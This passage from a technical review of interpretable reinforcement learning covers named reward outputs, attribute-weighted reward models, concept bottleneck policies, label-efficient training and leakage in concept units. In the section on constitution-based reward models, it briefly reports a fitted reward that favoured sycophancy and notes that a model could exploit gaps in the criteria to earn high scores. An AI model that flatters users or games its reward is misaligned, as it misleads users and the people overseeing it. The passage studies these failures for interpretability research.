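The modules train together on a loss that adds an ordinary Q-learning error to an error for each type of question. The correct answers to the questions are computed from the rules of the grid, whereas the judging module in Self Reward Design learns only from its own verdicts. Another term penalizes contradictions, such as when the reachability module places a goal within five steps but the path module places it eight steps away. Training starts with simple questions and moves on to questions about routes.

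| Training | Reachability (Jaccard score) | Error in path length | Comparison accuracy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning only | 0.72 | 8.4 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Questions only | 0.99 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.97 | 2.1 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Adding the questions made the answers much more accurate but lowered the return from 0.89 to 0.82. The specialized modules increased the number of weights by about 40%, but they were worth having. Without them, the reachability score fell by 0.18, the error in path length grew by 5.1 and the return fell by 0.04.

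The middle row doesn't establish Zakershahrak's conclusion that knowing an environment and acting well in it require different internal representations. The network in that row had no training on rewards, so it would be expected to act badly whatever it represented. The results also come only from grids of up to 32 × 32 cells with no randomness, where a program can compute every correct answer.

A more basic weakness is that the policy module doesn't use the other modules' outputs. The reachability module could be right about every cell while the agent chooses its action for unrelated reasons. In reward decomposition and ESP, the named numbers determine the action, so they can explain it.

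### Reward models with named attributes

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network that scores each response. It usually learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and outputs one number. Like a single Q-value, this number doesn't show the reasons behind it, although it rates a finished response instead of predicting future rewards.

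In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) replace the single score with a weighted sum of named scores. They had a language model turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in their experiments. Each of three smaller models scored candidate responses on every one of these 89 criteria and also ranked the responses using the constitution as a guide. Gaebler and colleagues then fitted the weights that best reproduced each model's rankings.

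For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so the reward favoured responses that changed to suit the user's opinion, although the constitution discourages this. The preference was contained in a single weight, whereas an ordinary reward model would have spread it over millions. Gaebler and colleagues replaced that weight with a penalty, used the new reward to select responses, and trained the model on the selected responses. The trained model's ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. This was also true for written arguments, which were not in the training data.

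A criterion's definition can also keep a bias out. The criterion for discrimination measures whether a response treats two groups differently, but not which group benefits, so it can't encode a preference for stereotypes. When Gaebler and colleagues deliberately added gender stereotypes to the rankings, models trained with ordinary reward models learned the bias, while those trained with the weighted criteria mostly didn't.

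Named weights don't remove conflicts between goals. Raising the weight on helpfulness made responses to harmful requests more helpful, and therefore more harmful. Gaebler and colleagues also trained on the best of a fixed set of responses, which gave the models little chance to exploit gaps in the criteria. Full reinforcement learning would be a harder test, because a model could learn to earn high scores through behaviour that no criterion covers.

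Other reward models have named units inside the network. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) trains a layer of named concepts on preferences and concept labels at the same time. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) computes the score from features that a sparse autoencoder finds, so nobody has to write a list of attributes, but people have to interpret the features afterwards.

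### Unreadable layers beneath named outputs

All these methods keep ordinary hidden layers. In reward decomposition, the outputs can share most of their layers, as *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out. ESP has networks of three or four layers before and after its named predictions. In Gaebler and colleagues' method, a whole language model produces each score.

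The names therefore explain an action by its expected results, but they don't show what in the situation led to those expectations. If the racing car's collision output is −4.5, the network may have detected the obstacle, or only the skid marks that usually surround obstacles on the training tracks. Either would give accurate predictions on those tracks, but a network that relied on skid marks would miss an obstacle on a track without them.

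*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examines the layers below the outputs of ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 named attributes whose weights depend on the prompt. Nadaf calculated how much each of the 64 components in its 32 layers added to the final score, then replaced each component's activity on a good response with its activity on a bad one and measured how much the score changed. If the contributions were a good guide to how the model works, components with large contributions should have had large effects. The average correlation between the two was −0.03, compared with −0.26 for a reward model with a single score. Nadaf used only one pair of responses for each of three categories and averaged over the 19 attributes, so the result can't show how any particular attribute works. But it provides no evidence that naming the outputs made the layers below them readable.

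## How can hidden units be trained to stand for named concepts?

Hidden units, like named outputs, can have their own training targets. In a concept bottleneck, these targets are concept labels, and the action depends only on the units trained to predict them.

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020 for classification tasks. In an example that Grupen describes, a network grades arthritis from an image of a knee. It first estimates concepts such as the spacing of the joint and the presence of bone spurs, then computes the grade from these estimates alone. A policy network can have the same structure:

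π(s) = f(g(s))

Here s is the state, g converts it into concept values, and f converts those values into an action or action probabilities. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) uses this structure for DoorKey, a small grid game in which the agent must use a key to open a door and then reach a green square. g converts an image of the grid into 12 values, such as the positions of the agent and the key and whether the door is open. f receives only these 12 values, so the bottleneck shows which facts a decision depends on. It doesn't show how f combines them, because f, like g, also contains ordinary unnamed units. The agents in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) have several concept layers in a row.

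### Training for reward and for labels

The usual way to train such a network is to add a penalty for wrong concepts to the reinforcement learning loss:

L = L_RL + λ L_C

L_RL comes from whichever reinforcement learning algorithm the designer uses. L_C adds up the errors of all the concept units, and λ sets how much those errors count. For a concept with a numerical value, such as a distance, the error is the squared difference between the unit's output and the label. For a yes-or-no concept, it is the cross-entropy. If the door is open, a unit that outputs 0.8 has an error of 0.22, and one that outputs 0.3 has an error of 1.20.

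In joint training, both terms change the weights of g. Training can move a unit away from its label if this improves L_RL by more than it increases the penalty. A higher λ makes this less likely, but it can also stop the agent from learning its task. Grupen compared concept bottleneck policies with standard ones trained by PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The bottleneck policies earned about as much reward when λ was 0.5 or less, but did worse when it was above 0.75. When λ was 5 or more, their reward fell to zero in all but the easiest environment because the concept term dominated the gradient.

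The alternative is to train g on labelled states first, then freeze it and train f on its outputs, so the reward can't change what the units stand for. Koh and colleagues also tried training f on the true concept values, but this doesn't train f to handle g's mistakes.

Grupen tested something close to the frozen version by blocking the reward's gradient at the concept layer, so that g learned only from labels while f learned alongside it. In a simple cooking game, agents trained this way earned about as much reward as jointly trained ones. The reward signal apparently wasn't needed to train the concept units in that game, and blocking it removes one cause of leakage.

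### Studying a team by overwriting its concepts

Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck policies in *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2022) to find out how agents in a team work together. Total reward doesn't show this, since two agents can earn the same amount by cooperating or by working separately. Each agent in the paper had named units for facts about itself, the other agents and nearby objects, and the game supplied the true values.

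In the cooking game, two agents put tomatoes in a pot and deliver the soup. The researchers overwrote everything each agent's units represented about its teammate. The reward collapsed for one team, in which one agent fetched tomatoes and the other handled the dishes. It didn't change for another team, in which each agent cooked alone on its own side of the kitchen. In a kitchen where a divider forced the agents to pass items to each other, overwriting the units reduced the reward to nearly zero for every trained team.

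Overwriting one concept at a time hurt the cooperating teams only when that concept was the teammate's orientation. Their performance dropped even when the substituted orientation was one the agents had often seen, so the drop was not just an artefact of feeding f a value it had never received in training. When Grupen trained new teams without the orientation concept, they came to depend on whether the teammate was carrying soup. Grupen sees this reliance on a single signal as one reason such agents often cooperate badly with unfamiliar partners.

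The same method can reveal an agent that contributes nothing, because the team's reward stays the same when that agent's information about itself is wrong. In a capture-the-flag game, the method also distinguished a defender from an attacker. The defender's team did worse only when the researchers overwrote the defender's concepts for itself, one opponent and its own flag. The attacker depended on its concepts for both flags and all the players. Watching the game confirmed these roles.

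### When the list of concepts is incomplete

A strict bottleneck works only if the concepts include everything the agent needs. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this requirement by adding a residual channel, a group of unnamed units next to the named ones. The second part of the network receives both, so information that no concept covers can still affect the agent's action.

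They tested this in a game of tag, in which a team of defenders must keep attackers away from a goal. The attackers follow fixed strategies, and only the defenders learn. The five concepts are whether an opponent is within tagging range, the attackers' strategy (left, right or random), which opponent to pursue, and each opponent's relative orientation and position. The table shows how often the defenders won in simulation, averaged over two training runs.

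| Players per team | No concepts | All five concepts | Range, strategy and target only | Range, strategy and target, plus residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 83% | 23% | 51% |
| 3 | 16% | 74% | 27% | 55% |
| 5 | 31% | 78% | not reported | 32% |

Without the concepts for orientation and position, the strict bottleneck did little better than a network with no concepts. Adding the residual channel roughly doubled the bottleneck's win rate in the smaller games, though the results varied widely between runs. In the largest game, the version with the residual channel did no better than the network without concepts.

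The network trained with the full set of concepts won most often, but it also had an advantage unrelated to the bottleneck. Unlike the network without concepts, it was trained on labels that indicated which features of the game matter. To separate the two effects, one could train a network on the same labels without forcing all the information through the named units.

The residual channel also makes the policy harder to interpret. In the two-player game it had 23 units alongside nine named ones, so the output of f could in principle depend on the residual alone. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore applied whitening, a transformation that reduces the correlation between units, to make the residual less likely to duplicate the concepts. But whitening removes only linear relationships. If a concept takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, a residual unit equal to its square is uncorrelated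 with it but still shows whether the concept is 0. The researchers also whitened only partially, because full whitening made training less stable.

### Correcting concepts on real robots

The residual channel had another disadvantage when Zabounidis and colleagues moved the two-player policies from simulation to real robots, which accelerate and steer differently. The strict bottleneck's win rate fell from 83% to 25%, and its concept predictions became much less accurate. When a program corrected the concept values at every step, the win rate rose to 95%. Most of the loss therefore came from errors in g, and f still worked well when its inputs were correct.

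The policy with a residual channel won 10% of its real games without corrections and none with them. Its named units didn't include orientation or position, the two concepts that mattered most. People couldn't correct the residual units either, because nobody knew what values these unnamed units should have.

Correcting more concepts didn't always help. The strict bottleneck won 80% of its games with corrections to orientation and position only, but 60% with corrections to range and target as well, apparently because the team then moved in ways that made the attackers' strategy harder to predict. Correcting only some units may therefore make the agent worse, even if every correction is right.

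In simulation, overwriting the units also changed behaviour in ways that matched their labels. Setting "in range" to true made an agent much more likely to try to tag, and setting the strategy to "left" or "right" sent the defenders to that side.

### Why labels are scarce in reinforcement learning

In all these experiments, the simulator supplied the true value of every concept at every step. Outside a simulator, a person or another model has to label each state. Ye and colleagues trained a single-agent version of Zabounidis and colleagues' method on five games, using between 1 million and 15 million labelled states per game. At ten seconds per state, a person would need more than five years of full-time work to label 4 million states.

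An agent reaches different states as it improves, so labelling a few thousand states in advance doesn't solve the problem. In DoorKey, an untrained agent rarely gets through the door, so early labels would mostly describe a closed door. After some training, the agent would spend much of its time in states that were rare in g's training data. Consecutive states are also nearly identical, so labelling every step of a game wastes most of the effort.

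### How LICORICE chooses what to label

LICORICE, the method of Ye and colleagues, spreads a fixed number of labels over several rounds. For PixelCartPole, their image-based version of cart-pole, the limit is 500 labelled states over four rounds, or 125 per round.

Each round begins with the current policy playing the game. The program keeps each state as a candidate for labeling with a probability of 2%, so that the candidates are well spaced in time. It stops when it has ten times as many candidates as it can label. For PixelCartPole, it collects 1,250 candidates from about 62,500 steps.

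It then picks the most useful candidates with an ensemble, which here means five concept networks trained separately on the labels collected so far. States on which the five disagree are probably the ones where a label would teach them most. For concepts with separate categories, the disagreement score is

α(s) = 1 − (votes for the most common answer) / 5

| Answers from the five networks | Score |
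|---|---|
| All five agree | 0 |
| Four against one | 0.2 |
| Three against two | 0.4 |
| Two, two and one | 0.6 |
| All different | 0.8 |

A yes-or-no concept can't score above 0.4, because at least three of the five networks must agree. For numerical concepts, the score is the variance of the five predictions. If the networks estimate the pole's angle in radians as 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.04, the variance is 0.00005. If they estimate −0.10, 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10, the average is still 0.03 but the variance is 0.007, 140 times as large, so the second state gets a label first. The five networks train again before each new batch of 20 labels. The score can't detect an error if all five networks make the same one.

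When the round's labels are used up, the program trains g on all the labels so far, then freezes g and trains f by reinforcement learning. The improved policy collects the candidates for the next round. Alternating keeps the reward from changing the concept units, while g still gets labels for the states that the improved agent visits.

In the two hardest games, f sometimes failed to unlearn behavior from early rounds. Ye and colleagues therefore trained a new f from random weights at the end, penalizing it for acting too differently from the old one. Without the penalty, the new agent might reach states for which g has no labels.

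### Results with a few hundred or a few thousand labels

The five games were PixelCartPole, DoorKey, DynamicObstacles (a small grid with moving obstacles) and the Atari games Boxing and Pong. Ye and colleagues compared LICORICE with three simpler ways of using the same budget: labelling the first states the agent sees, labelling states at random times, and choosing states by disagreement but only at the start of training. The table shows rewards as a percentage of the reward an agent gets when its input is the true concept values. The concept error is the share of wrong values, except in PixelCartPole, where it is the mean squared error.

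| Game | Labelled states | LICORICE: reward | LICORICE: concept error | Best simpler method: reward | Labels used without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 500 | 100% | 0.02 | 36% | 4 million |
| DoorKey | 300 | 99% | 0.05 | 89% | 4 million |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 99% | 0.00 | 99% | 1 million |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 100% | 0.05 | 96% | 15 million |
| Pong | 5,000 | 100% | 0.24 | 98% | 10 million |

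With unlimited labels, the agents earned between 97% and 100%, so LICORICE lost almost no reward while using thousands of times fewer labels. Its advantage over the simpler methods was large only in PixelCartPole and DoorKey.

Different parts of the method mattered in different games. Using a single round reduced the reward in PixelCartPole to 53%. Removing the spacing between samples reduced the reward in DoorKey to 78%, and the labelled states became much more alike. Removing the disagreement score reduced the average reward in DynamicObstacles to 58%, with very large differences between runs. In Boxing, removing any one part reduced the reward by at most two percentage points.

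The Pong results show that a high reward is weak evidence that units match their labels. With only 1,000 labelled states, the agent earned 99% of the maximum reward although 65% of its concept values were wrong. Many of these errors may have been small, because Pong's concepts have between 88 and 704 possible values and a near miss counts as wrong. But f trains on whatever g produces, so the agent can also learn to play well using a unit whose values are wrong in a consistent way and would mislead a person reading them.

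The label counts also somewhat understate the work human labellers would have to do. One label covers every concept in a state, so 300 labels in DoorKey require 3,600 separate answers. Ye and colleagues chose the number of rounds for each game and budget by comparing results, and a designer who did the same with human labellers would need labels for the trial runs too. In the experiments, the labels came from the games' code or memory rather than from people, so the effect of human mistakes remains untested.

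To test interventions, Ye and colleagues corrupted the concept values in four of the games, for example by changing each discrete value at random with a probability of 20%. The reward fell, then recovered as they restored the true values one concept at a time. In DoorKey, changing only "door open" changed the agent's next action. The researchers knew where these artificial errors were, but a person watching a real agent would first have to notice which value was wrong.

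### GPT-4o as the labeller

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, could replace the human labeller. Ye and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave it written instructions for each game and kept the same budgets.

| Game | GPT-4o's labelling error | Reward with GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 0.24 | 6% |
| DoorKey | 0.30 | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles | 0.13 | 88% |
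| Boxing | 0.82 | 22% |
| Pong | 0.87 | 13% |

In the two grid games, g had almost exactly the same error rate as GPT-4o, the labeller, so it had learned GPT-4o's mistakes along with its correct answers. The agents still did fairly well, but their concept values would often mislead a reader. GPT-4o was wrong about whether the door was open 38% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

PixelCartPole was hard partly because a single frame doesn't show speed. GPT-4o's labels for the pole's angle were also too inaccurate to be of much use for balancing it. Their mean squared error was 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1 radians, or nearly half the largest possible angle of 0.21 radians. Ye and colleagues describe the errors for both the angle and the cart's position as small, but the same mean squared error is small only for the position, which ranges from −2.4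 to 2.4.

More labels didn't always help. In DynamicObstacles, 200 labels from GPT-4o led to 93% of the maximum reward and 300 led to 88%, but this difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

### Newer ways to use vision-language models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and more recent methods use stronger models or depend less on each answer. One option is to ask the model for a program instead of a label. In *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o first lists the features that matter in a game, such as the position of the next gate in skiing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then writes code that computes these features from an image already divided into objects. The code is too slow for training, so a small network learns from 7,000 images to reproduce its results, and runs about 20,000 times faster. A tree-shaped policy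 trained on these features performed nearly as well as an ordinary image-based network in three games.

For most yes-or-no features, the small network agreed with the code in more than 95% of cases. This measures how well the network copied the code, not whether the code was right. But a person can read the code to see exactly how it defines a feature. *GRAIL* (2026) also has a language model write functions for concepts, such as "left", whose meaning depends on the game.

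Another option is to use the labels in training without making the action depend on them alone. In Mao, Liu and colleagues' *CDE* (2025), a vision-language model marks the pixels of an important object, such as the handle of a microwave door. A robot's policy network learns to reproduce these outlines from its internal activity, and the robot gets extra reward for visiting states where the network still does this badly. In four of five simulated tasks, this worked better with the model's imperfect outlines than the alternatives did, including feeding the outlines directly into the policy. Bad labels do less harm because the network can use other information, but this also means the outlines can't fully explain its actions.

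A strict bottleneck can also work with machine-made labels if the questions are simple enough. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a model such as GPT-5.1 answer yes-or-no questions about images from a robot's camera, such as whether the bread is inside the microwave. A concept layer learns from these answers, and a decision tree then chooses the robot's next skill, such as opening or closing the microwave. The tree learns from examples of the right skill, not from rewards.

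Wen and colleagues measured how much of each task the system completed before its first wrong choice. Given the previous step's concepts, it averaged 95% for storing fruit and snacks, 85% for heating bread, 95% for serving cola and 37% for making coffee. A vision-language model that chose the skills directly reached 43%, 68%, 20% and 5% on the same tasks, but it had only a task description and no training examples. Label quality mattered a great deal. When the researchers replaced the yes-or-no answers with scores from CLIP, an older model that rates how well an image matches a phrase, performance dropped in all four tasks and the trees became larger.

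In one error, the robot was about to open the microwave although the bread was already inside. The unit for "bread inside microwave" had a value of 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578. Setting the unit to 1 made the robot choose to close the microwave instead, without retraining. Wen and colleagues warn that the labelling model may be unreliable for subtle visual states and complex spatial relations. The coffee task, where the system did worst, depends on both. For bottlenecks in general, *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) proposes refining concepts from vision-language models with a small number of additional annotations.

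## Do units still mean what their labels say after training?

A unit trained on yes-or-no labels usually outputs a number between 0 and 1. A person reads anything above 0.5 as "true", but the next layer receives the exact number. Training can therefore make the exact number carry information that the label doesn't cover.

### How one unit can carry two facts

Suppose an agent plays a version of Pong in which the paddles slide left and right along the top and bottom of the screen. It has a unit labelled "ball is left of paddle" but no unit for the opponent's position. After training, the unit might have these outputs, made up for illustration:

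| Ball | Opponent | Output | Read as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of paddle | On the left | 0.9 | True |
| Left of paddle | On the right | 0.6 | True |
| Right of paddle | On the left | 0.4 | False |
| Right of paddle | On the right | 0.1 | False |

The reading is correct in every row, so the unit's concept accuracy is 100%. But the four outputs also encode the opponent's position, which the next layer can use to aim away from the opponent. Someone reading the unit would think the shot depended only on the ball.

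The penalty for wrong concepts discourages this only weakly. When the ball is on the left, an output of 0.9 has a cross-entropy error of 0.11 and an output of 0.6 has an error of 0.51. Training can keep the information and avoid most of the penalty by moving both outputs close to 1. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.97 have errors of only 0.01 and 0.03, and a later ReLU unit with a weight of 100 and a bias of −98 converts them to 1 and 0.

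Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. Suppose the ball is on the left, the opponent is on the right, and the unit wrongly outputs 0.4. A person correctly changes it to 1. The next layer treats 1 much like 0.9, which means "opponent on the left", so the agent aims right, straight at the opponent, and takes a worse shot than it would have without the correction.

### Why accurate predictions don't rule out leakage

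Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained pairs of image classifiers that looked equally good by the usual measures. In one pair, both networks had concept and task accuracies of 1.000, but λ, the weight on the concept labels, was 0.1 for one and 0.01 for the other. The researchers then replaced the units' outputs with the true concept values. The network with λ = 0.1 lost no accuracy. The network with λ = 0.01 ended up 67 percentage points below what an output layer trained on true values could achieve, because its output layer had depended on something other than the concepts.

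Raising λ reduced leakage in these experiments but never to zero, and very high values made training fail.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that freezing the concept units before training the rest doesn't solve the problem either. They trained two units to recognize handwritten digits, "is 4" and "is 5", and froze them. They then trained a second network to predict from the units' outputs whether a digit was odd or even, using images that contained no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were always false, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The "is 4" unit's confidence depends on how close an image is to the boundary between 4s and other digits, and this distance reveals a good deal about which digit it is. LICORICE also freezes its concept network, so it is open to the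 same kind of leakage.

Labels become less accurate when the network has no unit for a concept the task needs. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the network had units for only two of them. An ordinary network given the true values of those two facts scored 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999 because its two units also carried information about the third fact.

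### What rounding fixes

Rounding the Pong unit's output to 0 or 1 removes the leak shown in the table. Both 0.9 and 0.6 become 1, so the next layer can no longer use the difference between them to locate the opponent.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared rounded and unrounded units on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts. An unrounded network with a low λ named the species correctly in 82.1% of photographs but got all the concepts right in only 0.1%. A network with binary concepts got all of them right in 68.0% of photographs and the species in 79.5%. Correcting concepts by hand improved the binary network and made the leaky ones worse. When the binary network predicted concepts one at a time, using its earlier answers, it got all the concepts right in 81.4% of photographs and the species in 81.7%. Rounding therefore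 lowered species accuracy only slightly, but the 112 concepts contained everything needed to identify the species.

A rounded unit's mistakes can still carry extra information. If the Pong unit were wrong only when the opponent was in the far right corner, any layer that could detect the mistake from other units could infer the opponent's position. Parisini and colleagues avoid this by also training the next layer on true concept values, so it never learns to use the errors. Many concepts in reinforcement learning are numbers, such as the angle of a pole. Rounding an angle to the nearest degree leaves much more room for extra information than rounding to 0 or 1.

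Rounding also doesn't show that the concepts are the right ones. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced meaningful concepts with yes-or-no questions that divided digit images at random. A network given the true answer to one question for each image could tell odd digits from even ones 56% of the time. With the answers to 100 questions, it could do so 78% of the time. No unit leaked extra information, since each value was exactly the answer to its question, but the questions meant nothing to a person. A rounded layer can therefore support good decisions for reasons that its labels don't explain.

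### Penalizing everything except the concept

Almudévar and colleagues require that I(Z; X | C) = 0, which means that a unit carries no information about the input beyond the concept. This rules out all of these leaks. The extra information can be measured in bits. If the opponent is equally often on either side, the Pong unit carries 1 extra bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A rounded unit that is always right carries 0 extra bits, and one that is wrong 5% of the time for each value of the concept carries 0.29.

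Ordinary concept training rewards a unit for containing its concept but not for leaving anything out. The remedy is a minimal concept bottleneck, which adds a third term to the loss:

loss = task loss + β × concept loss + γ × Σ (unit − target)²

The target depends only on the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, it is 3 when the concept is true and −3 when it is false. Any positive output counts as true. If the Pong unit gave 3.4 with the opponent on the left and 2.6 with the opponent on the right, the concept loss would be low in both cases, but the new term would be 0.16 and would fall to zero only when both outputs reached 3. The method also adds random noise to each unit, so the next layer can't recover a tiny difference between outputs by scaling it up.

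Almudévar and colleagues tested this only on image classification. They left some relevant properties out of the concept list, then measured how much of the remaining uncertainty about those properties the concept layer removed. A score of zero means no leakage of this kind. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with the highest setting of γ.

| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, minimal | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, minimal |
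|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty hardly changed concept accuracy, which was 100% with and without it on both sets of simple objects. This is another case in which perfectly accurate units leaked information. Ordinary bottlenecks even kept information about properties irrelevant to the task, and the penalty removed that information completely.

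The sharp drop in task accuracy on simple objects shows how much the ordinary networks had relied on leakage. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this isn't a bad result, since a network without leakage has no access to information its concepts leave out. For an agent, though, the drop could mean failing at the task. A lower γ gave a compromise on MPI3D, with 10.7% leakage and 92.7% accuracy. The penalty had little effect on everyday photographs, which is discouraging for robots that rely on cameras.

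### The case for keeping some leakage

Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that networks should be allowed to leak information as long as people can still correct them. The information missing from the concept list has to be kept separate from the part of the network that a correction overwrites.

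One test used bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A network with 500 unnamed units next to the 22 named ones identified 73.3% of species, compared with 47.6% for a network without leakage, and predicted the concepts about equally well. Correcting its named units did not help until Espinosa Zarlenga added a loss term for mistakes the network makes when all its named units hold their true values. With this term, the network also relied on nearly the same concepts as the one without leakage. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five largest weights were on the same concepts in both networks, compared with 2.0 without the term.

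This design resembles the residual channel that Zabounidis and colleagues gave their robots, and corrections didn't help those robots. Training with true values in the named units might have helped, but the evidence for that method comes from classifiers. The method also doesn't show a person all the reasons for an action, because 500 of the inputs to the decision still have no names.

### Measurements in classifiers and evidence from agents

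Recent studies, again of classifiers, measure leakage more directly. Parisini and colleagues calculate how much more information a unit carries about the correct answer than the true concept does, and how much more two units carry about each other than the true concepts do. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of 0.052 and 0.012 on these two measures for an ordinary concept bottleneck, and 0.098 and 0.024 for a version that represents each concept by a list of numbers. A third design scored almost zero, but only because it predicted the answer from the image without using its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore no evidence that a model uses its concepts. The comparison also used only one training run per design.

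*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a simpler test. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so they carry no information about any image, and retrains the network. Any accuracy above chance must then come from leakage. The paper's own design passed, but an older design whose output layer reads exact concept values leaked strongly.

The evidence for agents is mostly indirect. A 2025 thesis, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, still lists leakage in agents' bottlenecks as an open question. Zabounidis and colleagues' network with a strict bottleneck won nearly all its games on real robots when it received true concept values, so its later layers can't have depended heavily on leaked information. However, Parisini and colleagues point out that doing well with true values doesn't rule out leakage, though doing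 badly with them is a sure sign of it.

### Prism: concepts without names

Some methods let the agent form its own concepts and leave the naming for later. *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) did this for Go on a 7×7 board. A trained agent's network represented each position as 128 numbers, and a clustering program sorted these representations into 64 groups. A new policy then learned to choose moves from the group number alone, a narrow bottleneck that carries at most 6 bits per position. The groups have numbers, such as C16, but no names.

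To check whether the groups affect play, Pravetz took 500 positions and replaced each one's group with five others in turn. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases. Some effect was expected because the group is the policy's only information about the board, so the figure mainly shows how often different groups lead to different moves.

A second test played random legal moves in one group of positions at a time. Doing this in C16, which covers 15.4% of positions, cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. Doing it in C47, the most common group at 33.0%, cut the win rate only to 90.6%. So the choice of move matters a lot in C16, but that could be true of any set of critical positions, whether or not they share something a person could name. Playing random moves in a random 15.4% of positions would have been a useful comparison.

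Two other results make it harder to attach names. When Pravetz repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the groupings agreed only modestly, scoring 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical, so a name for C16 might not fit any group in the next run. One agent put every position it met into the same group, so its single "concept" gave it no information about the board, yet it won 98% of its games against this opponent. In the Atari game Breakout, where the right move depends on how the ball is moving, the method did no better than random play.

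### Names added after training

*Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) goes further and names the concepts its agents discover. The agents fight as a team in StarCraft. Each has 16 concept slots, and each slot has a probability that blends two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". Training uses no labels, but one loss term requires the concepts to contain enough information to reconstruct what the agent sees. This gives the slots some connection to the game, but it pushes them to hold more information about the input, which is the opposite of what a minimal bottleneck does.

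To name the slots, the researchers measured how strongly each one affects the reconstruction of each part of the agent's view, such as "enemy 1" or "own state". A program then assigned each of the 11 parts to a different slot to maximize the total strength. Every part therefore gets exactly one slot, even if its information is spread over several slots or one slot holds several parts.

They then forced the probability of one slot at a time to 0 or 1 in a battle of three allies against five enemies. The unmodified team won every game. The table shows some of the win rates.

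| Slot | Name | Forced to 0 | Forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C9 | Enemy 3 | 0% | 30% |
| C11 | Own state | 0% | 60% |
| C2 | Enemy 1 | 10% | 20% |
| C14 | Movement direction | 10% | 70% |
| C0 | Enemy 5 | 70% | 80% |
| C6 | Teammate 2 | 90% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only ten episodes. Ten losses out of ten leave little doubt that C9 matters. But nine wins out of ten are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, so the result for C6 might be chance.

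Even the clear results don't show that the names are right. Forcing C9 to 0 would make the agents lose games whether it stood for enemy 3, for enemies in general, or for a mixture that no word describes. A better test would be to watch what the agents do when C9 is forced to 0. If it stands for enemy 3, they should ignore that enemy and keep fighting the other four. If they stop fighting altogether, the name is too narrow.

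The best evidence that a unit matches its name is for C2. Sun and colleagues plotted its activity for one agent over one episode, alongside that agent's distance from enemy 1. The activity rose when the enemy came close, fell as it moved away, and dropped sharply when it died. This fits the label, but the plot doesn't include the other enemies, and enemies in a battle often approach together. Comparing C2's activity with the distances to all five enemies over many episodes would show whether it follows enemy 1 in particular.

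### The four tests applied to each kind of unit

The table applies the four tests of a label to units whose names came before training.

| Test | Hand-set units | Units from rules | Units trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active when the concept holds, and only then | The fish's food detectors pass in every view that can occur; "unknown" misses hazards with familiar colours | Usually true at first, but training can add inputs or move the threshold | From almost always right to wrong in 65% of cases (Pong with 1,000 labelled states) |
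| No other information | The food detectors pass; the cheetah's stable-pose units also reveal how far a body part is from the pose | A "right of centre" node outputs 0.52 near the centre and 0.88 further out, so it also reveals distance | Often fails in image classifiers; largely unmeasured in agents |
| Later layers use it as the label suggests | Readable in the fish, but failed lavaland networks had normal-looking weights | Readable in a small tree with sharp decisions | Hard to read, because ordinary hidden layers usually follow |
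| Changing it has the predicted effect | Stronger avoidance of "unknown" tiles cut lava crossings to nearly zero | Advice about enemies led to the most captures, but nobody switched off single units | Setting the attackers' strategy to "left" sent the defenders left |

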